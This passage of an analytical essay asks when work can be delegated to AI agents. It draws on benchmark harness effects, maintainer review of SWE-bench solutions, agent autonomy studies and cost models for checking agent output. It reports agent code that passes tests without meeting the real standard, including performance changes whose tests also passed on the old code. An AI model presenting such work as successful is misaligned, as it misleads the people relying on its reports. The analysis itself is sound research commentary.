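OpenAI had already described the problem in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the private reasoning of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed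 old messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
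|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, max for the Standard harness and high for the Provider Adapter. At the same effort level, changing the harness changes the score by 36 to 81 points. Effort greatly affects the score with the Standard harness but hardly affects it with the Provider Adapter, so whether more reasoning is worth paying for depends on the harness. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every effort level, costing $17,332 instead of $26,098 at max.

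The model matters too. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent. That score, reached without the extra memory, is also higher than the 38.3 per cent Sol reached with it, though the two scores come from different sets of games.

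### Guidance and second attempts

Upwork, a freelance marketplace, studied agents that received a second attempt along with guidance from a human expert. It did not determine how much of the gain came from the guidance and how much from the second attempt.

Letting an agent retry a task can help a lot, even if nothing else changes. If an agent has a 40 per cent chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts (1 − 0.6²). Attempts at the same task are seldom fully independent, so the real gain will usually be smaller. Still, in the accounting tests of Benchek and colleagues, the best results were much higher when one success in eight attempts was enough than when all eight had to succeed.

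A fairer test of guidance would give every agent a second attempt but give expert comments to only half of them, chosen at random. The agents without comments would still need to be told that they had failed, so somebody would have to check their work. A second attempt at a reconciliation, for example, is of little use to a bookkeeper who can't tell whether either attempt is good.

Feedback also makes it harder to tell what an agent did by itself. Programmers usually propose a change to shared software through a *pull request*, which the project's maintainers can discuss, send back, or merge into the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 pull requests from AI agents to see whether the merged ones reflected the agent's own work or depended on reviewers' comments and direct repairs by people. It concluded that an agent's performance can't be judged only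 by whether its pull request was merged. If a reviewer had to correct the code before merging it, the project delegated the change only partially.

### Success in chat and through the API

People who use a model in a chat can correct it as they go. Firms more often use it through an *application programming interface* (API), which lets their software send requests to the model and use the answers automatically. Anthropic (2026), in its *Economic Index report: Economic primitives*, compared success in the two settings using a million chat conversations and a million API transcripts from November 2025. Most came from the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the report's shorter companion piece, *New building blocks for understanding AI use* (Anthropic, 2026). Claude estimated how long each task would take a person working alone and judged whether the task had succeeded.

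Through the API, success fell from about 60 per cent for tasks of under an hour to roughly 45 per cent for tasks of five hours or more. A line fitted to the API results reached 50 per cent at 3.5 hours. In chat, success fell much more slowly, and the fitted line would reach 50 per cent at about 19 hours if extended that far. On METR's benchmark, the same model's 50 per cent time horizon is about two hours.

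Anthropic suggests that conversation breaks a long task into shorter steps and lets the user correct the model after each one. The API transcripts in the sample contain only a single exchange, so they leave no room for such corrections. If Anthropic is right, the 19-hour figure doesn't measure how long a task a user can hand to Claude and leave unattended, because a user who reads each answer and decides what to ask next is still doing part of the work. The API figure is a better measure of full delegation.

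However, users chose which tasks to bring, and this could produce much of the difference even if conversation had no effect on success. Suppose a tax adviser asks Claude for long memos only on subjects it handles well. The long tasks in her data will be unusually easy, so success will seem to fall slowly with length. Anthropic acknowledges that people may avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, which makes the success rates too high for tasks in general. It also expects users to select tasks differently in the two settings, because API customers look for work they can automate and chat users look for work that benefits from several rounds. API use also covers a narrower range of tasks.

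Claude's judgements of success may not be comparable either. In a conversation, Claude can see whether the user complained, but in a single exchange it has little more than its own answer to go on. To isolate the effect of conversation, researchers would have to randomly assign the same tasks to the two settings and have someone other than Claude grade the results.

### Tests passed and code merged

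The same work can pass or fail depending on the standard for accepting it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) applied two standards to the same code. The first came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from real open-source projects, which counts a solution as correct if it passes a set of automated tests. For the second, METR paid four active maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 pull requests from five models as they normally would. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

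Maintainers don't always agree on what is good enough. They accepted only 68 per cent of 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already merged. METR therefore expressed each model's result as a percentage of that figure, so a model whose solutions the maintainers accepted 34 per cent of the time scored 50 per cent. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below their pass rate on the tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the solutions that passed. Some of the rejected solutions ignored the project's conventions, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not fix the problem.

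METR also converted both sets of results into 50 per cent time horizons.

| Model | Judged by tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks above Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet when the standard is passing tests, but below both when it is maintainers' approval. Under the additive formula *a*(*s*) + *h*(*c*) ≥ *d*(*t*), a stricter standard would set every model back by the same amount, so their order would not change. The reversal is plausible because METR found that GPT-5 wrote much lower-quality code than Anthropic's models. But the sample covers only 95 problems within a narrow range of lengths, and METR warns that these horizons are less stable than its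 usual ones. The gap between the two columns is much stronger evidence than the order of the models within each column.

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt, without the comments a human programmer would normally receive, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study is also a year old. However, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient.

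Automated tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different but valid solution. METR checked a small set of solutions that had failed the tests and found valid ones for only one of 27 problems.

Later work has tried to build the maintainers' standard into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote the marking criteria and decided which failures should block a merge. One task asked for a single function to handle every warning a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 failed because it used the function only for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see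 the same text, but if somebody later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, the remaining lines would still be printed as before.

Opus 4.8 had the best FrontierCode score in June 2026, at 51.8 per cent on the full set and 13.4 per cent on the 50 hardest tasks. Those scores are already dated, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's public leaderboard now uses version 2.0. Tests and a language model apply the maintainers' criteria, so a high score is only a prediction that a maintainer would accept the code.

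Maintainers merge a lot of agents' code, but merged code is not always good. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) looked at changes meant to tidy up existing code and found that projects merged 73.5 per cent of the agents' pull requests. Many of these introduced new warnings from an automatic code checker, often while removing old ones.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 merged changes that agents had written to make software faster. Of these, 18 met the study's criterion for delivering the improvement, and 9 had no significant gain or made things worse. Of 28 merged changes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them did not show an improvement. A merge therefore shows that somebody accepted the work, but D(*t*, *s*, *c*) also requires adequate grounds for accepting it.

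### How much autonomy people give an agent

Working conditions also include how closely the delegator supervises. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied this in millions of interactions across Claude Code and the company's API. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. Through the API they could see only single actions, such as running a program or sending a message, but these came from thousands of customers.

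The study measured a *turn* in Claude Code from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat. These figures for the longest turns describe a small group of ambitious uses.

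The increase was smooth, even when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that users could have given existing models more autonomy than they did. The first inference is reasonable, although users switching gradually to a new model would also smooth out any jump. The second needs more evidence, because a user who stops an agent after ten minutes may have good reason not to trust what it would do in the next ten.

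As users gained experience with Claude Code, they approved fewer actions in advance but interrupted more often. Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, but users can switch this off. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to beginners checking each action in advance, while experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. Some of the difference may arise because people who distrust the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

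Claude Code also limited its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The study does not show that it asked at the right moments.

Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how autonomous an agent is in practice. The evidence comes from one company's models, and Claude classified much of the data. Most of the findings on supervision concern programming, where work is easy to test and review before release. Anthropic expects that people may be slower to stop approving each step in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

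In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat autonomy as a design choice. They define five levels by the role left to the user, from operator to observer. A designer could thus put the same model into one product that waits for orders and another that works while the user watches.

The two accounts are compatible if the designer's choice sets the starting point. Anthropic made approval the default in Claude Code, and many users then moved away from it. A designer can offer users the role of observer, but users who don't trust the agent will keep interrupting it, and an agent that keeps asking questions will make its user a participant again. A product's stated level of autonomy is therefore only a rough guide to how much its agent has on a given day.

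### Does a good harness only reveal what the model could do?

Someone who believes that delegability depends on the system can reply that a harness only affects how much of the model's existing ability is visible. On this view, large differences in performance between harnesses are no reason to think that delegability also depends on working conditions.

For ARC-AGI-3 this is mostly right. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so the official harness removed information that Sol had learned to rely on. With that access restored, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to none. The harness is part of the system, so Astra in two different harnesses is two systems. The comparison is therefore evidence against attributing delegability to the model alone, but not against attributing it to the whole system.

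"What the model could do" has no clear limit. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. If every useful tool only reveals ability the model already has, that ability includes whatever it could do with the best software anyone might ever connect to it, but a firm can't delegate work to software it doesn't have.

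There may also be no single harness that gets the best performance from a model on every task, so somebody still has to choose one for the job. The ledger feedback that Tumpati and colleagues added made smaller models better at producing balance sheets but worse at spotting contradictions.

ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through the same simple interface, and the Provider Adapter tests a model with the features its developer built for it. A delegator usually needs the second kind of test, run with the product she will use.

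The reply is weaker for human feedback, because people often supply something the system lacks. People most often interrupted Claude Code to give it missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32 per cent of interruptions. When Claude stopped by itself, it was asking for missing credentials or access 12 per cent of the time. If a bookkeeper knows that an unexplained payment was a loan to the owner's brother, but nobody wrote this down, the system can't learn it from the records, whatever harness it uses.

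The reply does not apply to METR's comparison of tests and maintainers, because the model, the harness and the code were all the same and only the standard changed. One could call passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers two different tasks, because a task includes the standard by which someone accepts the result. The difference would then come from the task rather than the working conditions, but it still could not come from the system.

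## The cost of instructing, checking and redoing the work

Even when an agent works well, somebody has to explain the task, check the result and sometimes redo the work. Because a person does this, the time it takes can differ between two people who give the same task to the same agent. Delegation saves a person time only if explaining, checking and redoing take less time than doing the task herself.

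### A break-even rule

Suppose a bookkeeper needs *H* minutes to do a task by hand. Instructing an agent takes her *I* minutes, checking its result takes *V* minutes, and the work is acceptable with probability *p*. If it isn't acceptable, she throws it away and does the task herself. Delegating saves her time on average if

*I* + *V* + (1 − *p*) · *H* < *H*.

Suppose an accountant could do a reconciliation in 60 minutes. She needs 5 minutes to instruct the agent and 10 to check its work, and the probability *p* that she won't have to redo it herself is 0.7. Delegating would take her 5 + 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 33 minutes on average, so she should delegate.

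With the other numbers unchanged, checking might take 45 minutes if she has to look up each receipt by hand in a filing cabinet. Alternatively, she might know these accounts so well that she could do the whole reconciliation in 12 minutes.

| Case | Instructing | Checking | Doing it by hand | Expected cost of delegating | Delegate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 10 | 60 | 33 | Yes |
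| Slow checking | 5 | 45 | 60 | 68 | No |
| Expert delegator | 5 | 10 | 12 | 18.6 | No |

The task and the agent are the same in every row, and so is the agent's success rate. Only the conditions differ.

The rule simplifies to *p* > (*I* + *V*) / *H*, so delegating saves time only if the agent's success rate is above (*I* + *V*) / *H*. In the starting case this threshold is 15/60, or 25 per cent. An agent can therefore fail more often than it succeeds and still be worth trying, because each failure wastes only 15 minutes. With slow checking, the threshold rises to 83 per cent. For the expert it is 15/12, which is more than 1, so even a perfect agent would waste her time if she had to spend 15 minutes instructing it and checking its work.

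Instructions take less time per task when they can be reused. If the bookkeeper spends an hour writing instructions for a monthly reconciliation and reuses them for a year, the writing averages 5 minutes a month. This is presumably one reason people write the skill files that Lee and colleagues counted.

The rule is narrower than the relation D(*t*, *s*, *c*), which holds when the delegator has adequate grounds for accepting the result. The expert may have excellent grounds for accepting the agent's reconciliation and still be quicker doing it by hand. People often say they "can't delegate" a task when they mean it isn't worth the trouble.

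### Mistakes that get past the check

So far the bookkeeper has recognised every bad result. Suppose instead that she catches a share *q* of them, and that each one she misses costs *L* minutes later on. The expected cost of delegating becomes

*I* + *V* + (1 − *p*) · [*q* · *H* + (1 − *q*) · *L*].

If she catches 80 per cent of bad results and a missed one costs 600 minutes, perhaps because she has to correct a tax return, the starting case comes to

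5 + 10 + 0.3 × (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 600) = 65.4 minutes.

Now she should do the reconciliation herself. More than half of the cost, 36 minutes, comes from the 6 per cent of reconciliations in which she misses the agent's mistake. To break even, she would have to catch five bad results out of six.

This comparison understates the case for delegating if the bookkeeper makes mistakes too. Suppose that 5 per cent of the reconciliations she does by hand contain an equally harmful error that nobody notices. The total for doing the work herself is then 60 + 0.05 × 600 = 90 minutes. The total for delegating is 72.6 minutes, including the errors she makes when she redoes the agent's work, so delegating is again the better choice. A firm that has never audited its own staff's work doesn't know their error rate, which it needs to judge an agent.

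She could also skip the check. In the starting case that would take 5 + 0.3 × 600 = 185 minutes, which is much worse. But if we again treat her own work as free of errors, an agent that was right more than 91 per cent of the time would save her time without any checking. For the expert, who needs only 12 minutes, the agent would have to be right almost 99 per cent of the time. A better system can therefore help even the expert by making the check unnecessary, but she would need evidence that it is right that often.

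### Expert time in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) applied nearly the same rule to professional work. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. On average, a professional took 404 minutes to do one of these tasks, and an expert took 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt.

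Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the expected time with a model as

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) · *H*,

where *M* is the time the model takes, *R* the time an expert needs to review its work, and *w* the share of comparisons in which the expert preferred the model's work to the professional's. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39 per cent, which gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The expert therefore works only 1.12 times as fast with GPT-5 as without it.

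The same formula works with money instead of minutes. The table shows how many times cheaper each model makes the work, so a figure below 1 means the work costs more with the model than without it.

| Model | Win rate | No review | One try, then redo by hand | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
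| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

In the last column, the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, at an expected cost of (*M* + *R*) / *w*. For GPT-4o this nearly doubles the cost of the work, because the expert would have to review eight attempts on average.

GPT-5 is 474 times cheaper than a professional if nobody checks its work, and 1.18 times cheaper if an expert reviews it and redoes what falls short. The models in the table are several generations old, and newer ones presumably win more often. But if a review still took 109 minutes, even a model that won every comparison would make the expert only about 3.6 times as fast.

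The calculation understates the models' usefulness in one respect, because a delegator needs only acceptable work, whereas *w* counts only work that an expert preferred to an experienced professional's. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 attempts that had lost, they most often judged them acceptable but weaker than the professional's work. They rated about 29 per cent of these attempts as bad or catastrophic. If the expert had to redo only those, *p* would be above 0.8 and using GPT-5 would be a little more than twice as fast as working by hand.

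In other respects the calculation overstates the saving. It leaves out the time spent writing instructions, although each request came with its full context. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the requests to 42 per cent of their original length. A single try with GPT-5 saves about 44 minutes, so the saving disappears if writing a good request takes longer. The calculation also omits the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis, which made up roughly 3 per cent of GPT-5's losing attempts. But it understates the saving by leaving out the time that many firms would spend reviewing a professional's work anyway.

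### The price of running the system

Running the system also costs money, which the break-even rule can include as minutes added to *I* + *V*: the price of an attempt divided by the value of a minute of the delegator's time. In GDPval, GPT-5 cost about 76 cents per task, compared with $361 for the professional. At the wages used in GDPval, 76 cents buys less than a minute of an expert's time, so the price of the model hardly matters.

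The system's price matters more when it is high or the delegator's wage is low. In the starting case, delegating saves 27 minutes, which are worth $27 to a bookkeeper who earns $60 an hour and $5.40 to one who earns $12. If an agent charges $10 for a reconciliation, only the first bookkeeper should use it. Firms in low-wage countries may therefore have less reason to delegate the same task to the same agent, which the Agent Delegability Index doesn't take into account.

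The person who checks the work may also earn more than the person who would have done it. Suppose a clerk on $30 an hour could do a task in 60 minutes, but only a manager on $120 an hour can instruct the agent and check its work. The manager's 15 minutes cost $30, as much as the clerk's whole hour, and the clerk's time for redoing failed work adds $9 on average. Delegating to the agent then costs $39 instead of $30. But if the manager would also have spent 10 minutes checking the clerk's work, having the clerk do the task costs $50, so the agent is cheaper.

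### When the worker's choice hurts the employer

An employee who checks an agent's work often doesn't have to repair the errors she misses. In the example with imperfect checking, delegating takes 65.4 minutes of the firm's time on average. If somebody else repairs the missed errors, only 29.4 of those minutes are the employee's, so she will delegate even though the firm would be better off if she did the work by hand. If she skips the check, she spends 5 minutes and the firm loses 185.

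Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, built a mathematical model of this conflict. A worker chooses *d*, the probability that she delegates a task to AI, and *s*, the effort she puts into checking the result, each between 0 and 1. The AI gets the task right with probability *p*ₐ and the worker with probability *p*_w. If the AI is wrong, her check reveals it with probability φ(*s*), and she then does the task herself. The chance that the task ends well is

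(1 − *d*) · *p*_w + *d* · [*p*ₐ + (1 − *p*ₐ) · φ(*s*) · *p*_w],

and the expected cost is

(1 − *d*) · *C*_w + *d* · [*C*ₐ + *C*ᵥ(*s*) + (1 − *p*ₐ) · φ(*s*) · *C*_w],

where *C*_w is the cost of doing the task by hand, *C*ₐ the cost of running the AI, and *C*ᵥ(*s*) the cost of checking. These are the same ingredients as in the break-even rule, with a checker who misses errors and a human who makes them.

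The worker gains if the task succeeds, loses if it fails, and bears the cost of her effort. The employer has more to gain and lose, and bears only part of that cost. Workers differ in how good they are at finding the AI's errors (α) and how efficiently they do the task by hand (β).

For any given amount of checking, the worker's payoff changes linearly as she delegates more (as *d* increases). So if delegating a few tasks makes her better off, delegating all of them is better still. She therefore does all the work by hand, delegates all of it and checks, or delegates all of it without checking. A very small difference in skill can move her from one of these options to another.

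Huang and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that is right 65 per cent of the time and workers who are right 75 per cent of the time. Under their formulas and values, a worker with a checking skill of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1 does everything by hand. A worker who is equally efficient by hand (β = 0.8) but has a checking skill of 0.36 delegates everything and puts about three-quarters of the maximum effort into checking. She catches only about 35 per cent of the AI's errors, so her success rate falls slightly, from 75 to 74.3 per cent, and the employer ends up a little worse off with her than with the weaker checker.

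The employer loses more when workers are poor checkers. Suppose two workers both have a checking skill of 0.1, and doing the task by hand takes the first 1.3 units of effort and the second 1.5. The first works by hand, while the second delegates without checking, which raises her payoff from 3.0 to 3.1 but lowers the employer's from 7.05 to 4.9.

Giving workers a better AI can increase the harm. If the AI's success rate rises from 65 to 70 per cent, some workers who are bad at checking its output and used to do the task by hand start to delegate without checking, and their success rate falls from 75 to 70 per cent. The same upgrade benefits the employer where workers were already delegating. A firm that tested only the AI would see an improvement in both cases.

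The jumps are sudden partly because the model is linear. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows faster as a worker delegates more, some workers delegate only part of their work and the change becomes gradual. Varying the difficulty of tasks also makes it more gradual. In both versions, some workers still delegate when the employer would prefer that they didn't. Paying workers for checking reduces this problem if the employer can observe the checking.

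Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to real data, using diagnoses by 33 clinicians. One clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7 per cent of cases working alone and 39.5 per cent working with AI, while the time per case fell by about a third. This looks like the conflict in the model, but the clinician saw only 38 cases, so the drop in accuracy amounts to two cases. The researchers present it as an illustration, and the sample is too small to support a stronger claim.

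### Cheap work and scarce checking

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Catalini, Hui and Wu extend the conflict to the whole economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.) They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time and experience. Agents can do more every year, but people don't gain more hours to check their work. Catalini and colleagues call the growing difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to verify the *measurability gap*.

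The two costs divide work into four zones.

| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Catalini and colleagues use this to explain why chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can judge in seconds, were the first popular uses of AI. As agents take on longer and riskier work, more of it falls into the runaway risk zone, where a firm can get the work done almost for free but can't afford to check it. Competition still pushes the firm to use AI for this work, because the firm keeps the gains while other people bear some of the harm, much as the employee in the previous example leaves the missed errors to her employer.

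This can happen simply because doing the work becomes cheaper, even if checking each result costs as much as before. But Catalini and colleagues also expect people who can check the work to become scarcer. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing the routine parts of it, and agents are taking over those parts. Senior staff are turning what they know into training data for the systems that will replace them.

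The argument depends on people having to do the checking. If AI could do it, the cost of verifying would fall along with the cost of automating. Catalini and colleagues answer that an AI checker tends to have the same blind spots as the agent it checks, so it will miss the same errors and create false confidence.

An AI checker would help the bookkeeper only if it caught errors that she misses. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of bad results, as she does, takes almost no time to run and raises no false alarms. If its misses are unrelated to hers, only 4 per cent of bad results get past both of them, and the expected time for delegating falls from 65.4 to 39.5 minutes, so she should delegate again. If it misses every error that she misses, the expected time stays at 65.4 minutes.

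GDPval offers some evidence on how well AI can check work. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a grading model that agreed with human experts 66 per cent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time. They also told GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and inspect them before submitting them. This removed the stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs and reduced the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors from 86 to 64 per cent.

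These results suggest that the assumption is too strong as a general rule. AI can find faults visible on the page, and programs can check sums and proofs without taking up anyone's time. Catalini and colleagues hope for tools that condense an agent's behaviour into something an expert can read quickly, which would lower the cost of checking. But a grader that agrees with experts about which of two reports is better may still miss the one figure that would ruin a client, and OpenAI does not treat its grader as a full substitute for experts. The argument seems strongest for work whose standards are mostly unwritten, or whose errors come to light only years later.

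### One check for several steps

A person who delegates several steps in a row may not have to check each one. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, describe production as a sequence of steps, each of which a firm can carry out in one of three ways. A person does a *manual* step without AI. In an *augmented* step, AI does the work and a person reviews it, which is closer to delegation than to the step-by-step help that "augmentation" usually means. In an *automated* step, AI does the work and passes it straight to another AI step without human review.

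Demirer and colleagues give the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. She could do the first and last steps herself and ask AI for the report, leaving it to find and analyse the data. She would then review only the report. They call the three AI steps a *chain*.

If one request and one check take *t* minutes, and the AI succeeds at the steps with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃, the expected time for the chain is

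*t* / (*q*₁ · *q*₂ · *q*₃),

because all three steps have to succeed and the worker tries again until they do. With a single step, this is the same as GDPval's formula for repeated tries.

Suppose the bookkeeper wants an agent to collect the bank records, match them to the ledger and draft a report on the differences. Each request and its check together take her 10 minutes, and the agent succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time. If she checks all three steps, she spends an average of 3 × 10 / 0.9, or 33.3 minutes. If she checks only the report, she spends 10 / 0.9³, or 13.7 minutes.

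With a less reliable agent, checking each step separately is faster. At a success rate of 50 per cent per step, three separate checks take 60 minutes and the chain takes 80, because a failure at any step means starting again. The two methods break even at about 58 per cent. A small improvement that takes the agent past that point can therefore change how the bookkeeper organises the whole job, while a larger improvement that doesn't cross it may only make the current method a little quicker.

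Chains can also make it worthwhile to delegate a step that, on its own, a person would do faster by hand. Suppose the agent succeeds at the matching only 80 per cent of the time, and the bookkeeper can do it by hand in 11 minutes. If the matching were the only step, she should do it herself, since delegating it would take 10 / 0.8 = 12.5 minutes. But if she does it by hand within the chain, she has to check the collection and the report separately, for a total of 33.2 minutes. Leaving all three steps to the agent takes 10 / (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9), or 15.4 minutes.

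The order of the steps also matters. In an example from Demirer and colleagues, each step of a ten-step job takes 5 minutes by hand or 1 minute to manage with AI. The AI always succeeds at five of the steps but succeeds at the other five only one time in ten. If the two kinds alternate, the best arrangement takes 30 minutes. If the five easy steps come first, the AI can do them in one chain that takes 1 minute to manage, and the whole job takes 26 minutes. Preparing a lecture resembles the second case, because research, examples and slides come in one block. In tutoring, the same activities are mixed with the student's questions.

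This assumes that the final check takes no longer when nobody has checked the earlier steps, and that it reveals any failure in them. Neither assumption is safe in accounting. If the bookkeeper needs 25 minutes instead of 10 to check a report whose sources she hasn't seen, the chain takes 34.3 minutes and loses its advantage. And if the agent collected the wrong month's records, the figures in its report could still all agree with each other, so her check could miss the mistake.

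Tomašev and colleagues recommend the opposite, which is to keep splitting a task until somebody can verify each piece. Which approach is better depends on whether the final result exposes earlier mistakes. When a program doesn't run, the failure usually reveals a mistake, so a programmer can let an agent work through several steps before checking. A reader usually can't detect mistakes in a summary of fifty contracts from the summary alone, because it doesn't show what the agent left out.

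Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of chains in the way people use AI. They combined the tasks of 872 occupations in O\*NET with ratings of exposure by people and with Anthropic's records of what people use Claude for. O\*NET doesn't put tasks in order, so they asked GPT-5-mini to arrange each occupation's tasks in a sensible sequence. They report three findings:

- tasks that people do with AI tend to come next to one another;
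- where exposed tasks are more scattered through the sequence, people do a smaller share of the occupation's tasks with AI, even if the share of exposed tasks is the same;
- people are more likely to do a given task with AI in an occupation where they also do the neighbouring tasks with AI.

For their third finding, Demirer and colleagues compared similar tasks in different occupations and found that the use of AI varied with the surrounding tasks. If delegability depended only on the task itself, the surrounding tasks should make no difference.

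The evidence for the theory is indirect, though. Claude's records show which tasks people use it for, but not whether anyone delegated several steps at once and checked only the last. The researchers also had to count about 1,000 of the 3,364 tasks in the records as manual because Anthropic had withheld the details of their use. A model guessed the order of the tasks. Ten other prompts produced somewhat different orders but similar results, and randomly shuffled orders did not show the same patterns. Occupations that use AI for neighbouring tasks may also differ in other ways, such as having younger staff, and the researchers do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

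### The work that remains

The value of a saved minute depends on what the person does with it, but the break-even rule values every minute equally. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has remarked that if AI does 90 per cent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 per cent. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, starts from this remark and asks when the remainder becomes a better job and when it becomes a smaller one with fewer people doing it.

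Part of his answer comes from the O-ring model, an economic theory in which one weak part lowers the value of the whole. Suppose the value of a lawyer's work is the quality of her document review multiplied by the quality of her strategy. If she scores 0.9 on review but, for lack of time, only 0.6 on strategy, the result is 0.54. If she delegates the review to an agent that scores 0.8 and uses the time to raise her strategy to 0.75, the result is 0.60. She gains even though she reviews documents better than the agent, because her weaker strategy was lowering the value of all her work. Gans and his co-author Avi Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

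A lawyer who delegates work to AI needs something useful to do with the time saved. That time is valuable if better and cheaper legal work attracts more clients, but otherwise the firm may need fewer lawyers. The case for delegating a task therefore depends partly on demand for the finished service, which can't be learned from a description of the task or a test of the agent.

Delegation also changes who can do the rest of the job. Gans describes an accounting clerk whose software takes over routine bookkeeping, leaving the clerk to handle exceptions, problems and conversations with clients. The job becomes harder, fewer people qualify for it, and wages may rise even as employment falls. If AI took over the most demanding part of another occupation, more people could do the rest and wages might fall.

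Firms can then divide the remaining work differently. In Gans's example, a hospital that starts using AI to read scans has to decide who will monitor the AI. It could give this job to the radiologists who advise other doctors, or hire a specialist. A specialist might check the AI's work faster, which would lower *V*, but passing work from one person to another also takes time. Demirer and colleagues include such hand-offs in their model and find that they can make one versatile worker cheaper to employ than two specialised ones.

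If agents do nearly everything except checking, a firm's output may depend on how many people can check their work. In *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) studied AI that helps workers without replacing them, and found that productivity is particularly sensitive to tasks that few people are available to do. Checking could become one of these tasks. An accounting firm with a hundred agents and two people able to review their work would gain more from a third reviewer than from another hundred agents.

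## Why capability and delegability can come apart

A firm with too few reviewers wants agents whose work needs less review. A higher success rate helps, but the firm also needs to know whether the agent will behave consistently from month to month, stop or ask when it can't handle a task, report its work truthfully, and stay within its *scope* (the actions the firm has authorised). An agent can do well on a benchmark and still fall short on any of these.

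### How mistakes add up

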